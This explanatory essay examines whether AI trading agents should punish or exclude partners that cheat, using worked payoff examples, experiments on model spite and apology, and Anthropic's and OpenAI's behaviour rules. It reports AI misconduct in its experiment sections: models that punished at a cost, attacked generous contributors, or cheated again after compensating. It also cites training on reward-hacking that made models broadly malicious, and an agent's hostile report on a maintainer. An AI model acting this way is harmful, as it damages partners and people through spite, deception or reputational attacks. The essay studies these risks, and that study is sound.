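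Human revenge may have developed in the last of these ways. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people base punishment more on the offense than on preventing future harm, and take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

The list also suggests that developers can select agents by each agent's own score instead of its rank, and remove vengeful examples from the training data. Training a trading agent in a market where sellers compete for a fixed number of votes, like Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, would be risky.

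### Penalties that training never triggers

Suppose training produces a group of agents that all cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, as in grim trigger. Nobody defects, so nobody carries out the punishment. Macé and colleagues point out that training then does not select against its harshness. They add that training may find a simple wish to punish more easily than a calculation of when punishment is useful.

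The same is true of permanent exclusion as long as nobody cheats. A buying agent that would suspend a cheat for two weeks, one that would ban it for life and one that would also sabotage it all earn 3 a week, so training doesn't favor any of them. Training also can't keep an agent from losing a useful response. In the simulations by Graser and colleagues, players could lose the ability to leave a cheat once everyone cooperated.

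Mistakes change this, because exclusion also hurts the excluder. Suppose the catering firm has a δ of 0.9, mistakes one honest delivery in a hundred for a cheat, and earns 1 a week while it excludes the supplier. The trade is worth 30 to the firm if it makes no mistakes. With mistakes, it is worth about 29.7 under two-week suspensions and about 28.3 under permanent bans. Training that includes such mistakes therefore favors suspensions over bans. It does little to discourage sabotage, unless the supplier strikes back. If sabotage costs the firm 0.1 each time, adding it to every suspension lowers the firm's total by less than 0.01, however much it damages the supplier.

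This correction works only if the firm is worse off without the supplier. A firm that can immediately find an equally good replacement loses nothing by banning innocent suppliers for life, so training won't discourage such bans. Macé and colleagues suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others, which would help here because the supplier's loss would then count against a needless ban.

### When self-interest is enough

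The case for exclusion without a punitive motive is a short chain of reasoning:

1. A supplier that has cheated will probably cheat again.
2. The buyer can therefore do better by leaving.
3. A buyer that looks after its own interests will leave.
4. The supplier can foresee this, so it has a reason to be honest even if the buyer doesn't care what happens to it.

The first step is less certain for software than for people, because an operator can make a cheating agent honest overnight by rewriting its instructions. This makes a promise to reform more believable and the threat to leave weaker.

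The second step fails when the cheat is still the best partner available. In the earlier example, the firm's other suppliers were worth 2 a week, and a supplier that cheated one week in four was worth 2.25, so a firm that compares only these figures will stay. But a suspension could change the supplier's behavior. If the firm buys elsewhere for two weeks and the supplier is honest from then on, the firm's total is 2 + 1.8 + 24.3 = 28.1, compared with 22.5 if it puts up with the cheating. Suspension is worthwhile if it has more than about an 8 percent chance of reforming the supplier. A firm with some patience therefore has a reason to suspend the supplier even if it has no wish for revenge.

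Self-interest gives a firm too little reason to hold out in two situations. If the trade will end in two weeks anyway, the firm will relent because it has no time to benefit from a reformed supplier. It may also relent if the benefit goes mostly to others. Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma, because each agent would prefer that others do the enforcing while it enjoys the resulting cooperation. A buyer that suspends its best supplier bears the whole loss, and every other buyer in the marketplace gets a more honest supplier without giving anything up.

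The third step depends on the agent acting on its interests, which language models often fail to do. The fourth depends on the supplier knowing how the buyer will act. A supplier that thinks AI agents are trained to be agreeable may cheat because it expects forgiveness, even if that expectation is wrong.

### Three substitutes for spite

A fixed rule is the simplest way to make an agent exclude a cheat when the agent would rather not. The firm might instruct its agent to suspend any supplier for two weeks after two unexplained short deliveries within ten weeks. The agent can follow this rule as it follows the firm's other instructions, without wanting the supplier to suffer.

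Language models seem able to follow such rules. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gave agents strategies written in plain language, some of which called for punishing both defectors and agents that failed to punish defectors. The agents always cooperated or defected as their strategies specified, and they very reliably punished the right targets. But when the instructions left the size of the penalty to the model, it set penalties too weak to deter, and defectors took over the population by the second iteration. The firm should therefore decide the length of a suspension in advance.

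Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes an exception where the lack of firm commitments would give others a reason to manipulate the model. A supplier that can win back its orders with a moving apology has a reason to manipulate the agent. But with a rule, the supplier can cheat just below the threshold by making one short delivery every ten weeks. The firm can also overrule its own agent when the suspension becomes inconvenient.

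A commitment that others can verify makes it expensive for the firm to overrule a suspension. Suppose the firm leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which it loses if it orders from a suspended supplier. If the supplier now promises honest trade worth 3 a week and the alternative is worth 2, going back at once would gain the firm 1.9 over the two weeks, less than it would lose with a deposit of 2.

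Spite serves as a commitment only if others can see it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which evolution does not favor unobservable preferences about others' welfare. Anyone can check a deposit, but it is hard to check what an agent wants. The deposit also stops binding the firm after two weeks, whereas a grudge may last. But somebody still has to establish that the supplier cheated, and if the evidence is wrong, the firm has locked itself into excluding an honest partner.

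An institution can take over the decision. The firm's agent reports the missing crates, and the marketplace hears the supplier's side and suspends the supplier if the report is true. No single buyer can lift the suspension by relenting, and all traders can share the cost of enforcement through a fee, which solves the second-order dilemma. But a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale loses most by suspending its largest sellers, which may also be the ones individual buyers find hardest to leave.

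In most trade, a simple rule and ordinary self-interest should be enough to deter exploitation. Deposits and hearings are worth their expense mainly where a partner who cheats is hard to replace.

### Worse deals, grudges and hostile reports

Agents known to be mild may get worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other agents may know little about an agent's preferences or may have settled on a strategy regardless of them. The first reason is weaker for a popular commercial model, because a supplier can test the same model a thousand times and learn that it never retaliates.

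A mild agent can still be firm. Most suppliers need to know only whether cheating will end their orders, and they can learn that from a published exclusion policy. Suppliers that care little about future trade will still cheat a mild buyer, so the company may also need to pay on delivery.

A more serious worry is that training an agent to exclude could teach it to bear grudges. Anthropic believes that training Claude in even a narrow behavior often changes its broader understanding of itself. It gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, which might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A model trained never to forgive a short delivery might similarly conclude that it is unforgiving.

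Experiments have produced worse changes than this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research in which models trained on narrow examples of bad behavior, including cheating to get a high reward, became malicious more generally. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used narrow training to produce models that mirror human antisocial behavior.

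The examples in these experiments showed bad conduct, though, and leaving a supplier that cheats is not bad conduct. What an agent learns probably depends a lot on how its training examples end. Examples in which the agent leaves, explains why and returns after the supplier has made amends may teach it something quite different from examples that all end in a lifetime ban. Developers could compare the two, or avoid the problem by putting the exclusion rule in the marketplace's software, so that the model needs no training in it.

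A ban on retaliation might also push agents toward hostile reporting, since a damaging report may be the only way they have left to hurt an exploiter. MJ Rathbun's article about the maintainer who refused its code shows what such a report could look like. The ban should therefore cover reports meant to hurt, and agents should have a legitimate way to complain. A complaint form with fields only for the date, the number of crates ordered, the number received and the evidence leaves little room for an attack on someone's character. Honest warnings are still a welcome replacement for retaliation, as Wu and colleagues' gossip experiment suggests.

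### Tests that separate exclusion from spite

An agent's refusal to deal reveals little about its motive. A useful test has to change something that matters to a spiteful agent but not to a prudent one, or the reverse. Macé and colleagues called for such tests in a 2023 article published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the center was developing tools to measure models' preferences and studying which kinds of training produce undesirable traits.

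#### Does the agent pay to deepen the loss?

Suppose a supplier has cheated an AI agent and the trade is over. The agent can leave for free, or it can leave and secretly pay 1 to make the supplier lose 5. Paying doesn't protect or deter anyone, so an agent that pays probably wants to harm the supplier.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design. Two players start with 100 points each, and each can give 50 to the other, who receives double that amount. The model gives its points and learns that its partner gave nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. An option to leave would improve the test, because a model might punish only to avoid ignoring the offense.

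*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of this kind on bystanders, comparing 4,068 agents built on four language models with more than 1,000 people. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could spend between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The game was anonymous and played only once, so the observer had nothing to gain.

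The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and price generally affected it less. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to price than the other two. Asking the models to rate their emotions first made them punish even more.

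This looks like vengefulness, but the models may have been applying a rule that unequal shares deserve punishment, without valuing the loss itself. The agents also had personas, and all four models are now old. A follow-up could let the observer choose how much to take away. If the division is 16–14, an agent enforcing equality should take only one or two points, while a vengeful one might take everything.

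Other tests have found harm that has nothing to do with revenge. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for envy. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points in one exchange to reduce its opponent's score, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same option on every turn. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that several small models punished the players who had contributed most to a shared pot. They did so from the first round, before anyone could have punished them. The option to punish lowered final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12. Tests for spite should therefore record whom an agent hurts as well as how much it gives up to do so, because an agent that attacks generous partners is dangerous even if it isn't retaliating.

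#### Does the agent stop once deterrence has been served?

A prudent agent should lose interest in punishing when there is nobody left to deter. The simplest way to test this is to vary who is watching. In the experiment by Cross and colleagues, fewer agents paid to punish when nobody would find out, which suggests that some punished to impress future partners. Many still paid, but the agents in the experiment were imitating people.

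A test closer to trade would tell the buying agent that the supplier is closing tomorrow, or that the supplier has repaid the crates and passed ten inspections, and then let the agent pay to extend the ban. An agent that accepts is doing more than protecting itself. Another version, based on the earlier test for refusals, would let the agent pay to spoil the supplier's deal with a new customer.

#### Does the agent accept repair?

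Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, paired each of four recent models with a copy of itself and tested how the two agents behave after one cheats the other. The researchers told both agents the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector received a penalty of 0 and its victim a penalty of 10. Each agent could apologize, and in a second experiment an apologizing agent could also take on part of the other's penalty. Both then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

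The table covers cases where one agent had cheated a cooperator. The first column of figures comes from the experiment without compensation, and the others from the experiment with it.

| Model | Victim cooperated after an apology alone | Cheats that paid compensation | Cheat cooperated after paying | Victim cooperated after receiving payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
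| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

Victims running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini always accepted repair when it came with a payment, even though the average payment covered half of the penalty or less. Mistral's victims almost never did. They had good reason to be wary, since four in ten of the Mistral agents that paid compensation cheated again, though a grudge could also explain their refusals. Claude's victims had reason for caution too, since most of the cheaters that paid them defected in the next round. Some Claude agents seem to have been confused, as they proposed to "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting.

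The agents chose whether to pay, so the results can't show that payment caused cooperation. They also can't distinguish spite from caution, because a victim could protect itself only by defecting, which hurt its partner. A better test would give the victim full compensation and a series of honest deliveries, then let it choose between trading, leaving and paying to harm the supplier. The victims in Chen's study kept shunning offenders that had repaid them, but they may have preferred partners that had never wronged them.

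### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules imply

The two companies publish rules for how their models should behave. These mostly concern a model's dealings with its users and developers, but they also affect trade.

Anthropic wants Claude to be open when it refuses. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage saying that Claude may keep its reasons private but should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and never do poor work while pretending to do its best. By the same standard, a buying agent should tell the supplier that it has stopped ordering and shouldn't quietly delay payments.

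OpenAI puts more weight on permission. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025. An agent must stay within the actions, subgoals and costs that its user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. A catering firm's agent could therefore switch between similar suppliers on its own, but it should ask before dropping the firm's best supplier as a warning to others. The preference for reversible steps also favors suspension over a permanent ban.

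OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's full set of rules for its models, also prohibits using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The phrase appears alongside manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, so it probably doesn't cover dropping a single supplier, though it might cover a blacklist that shuts people out of a whole market.

The *Model Spec* warns against sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which others may then amplify. It recommends expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that people need to understand why AI treats them as it does and be able to question that treatment. This supports showing the supplier a report about it and giving it a chance to reply.

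Most retaliation would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The *Model Spec* forbids models to break the law, whatever a user or developer asks, which would rule out flooding the supplier's order system. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid harmful actions in general. Legal forms of spite are harder to judge. If a firm told its agent to outbid the supplier's new customers purely to ruin the supplier, the agent might struggle to tell this from ordinary competition.

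Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the *Model Spec* in 72 percent of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The tests cover topics ranging from safety to tone, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would treat a supplier that had just cheated it.
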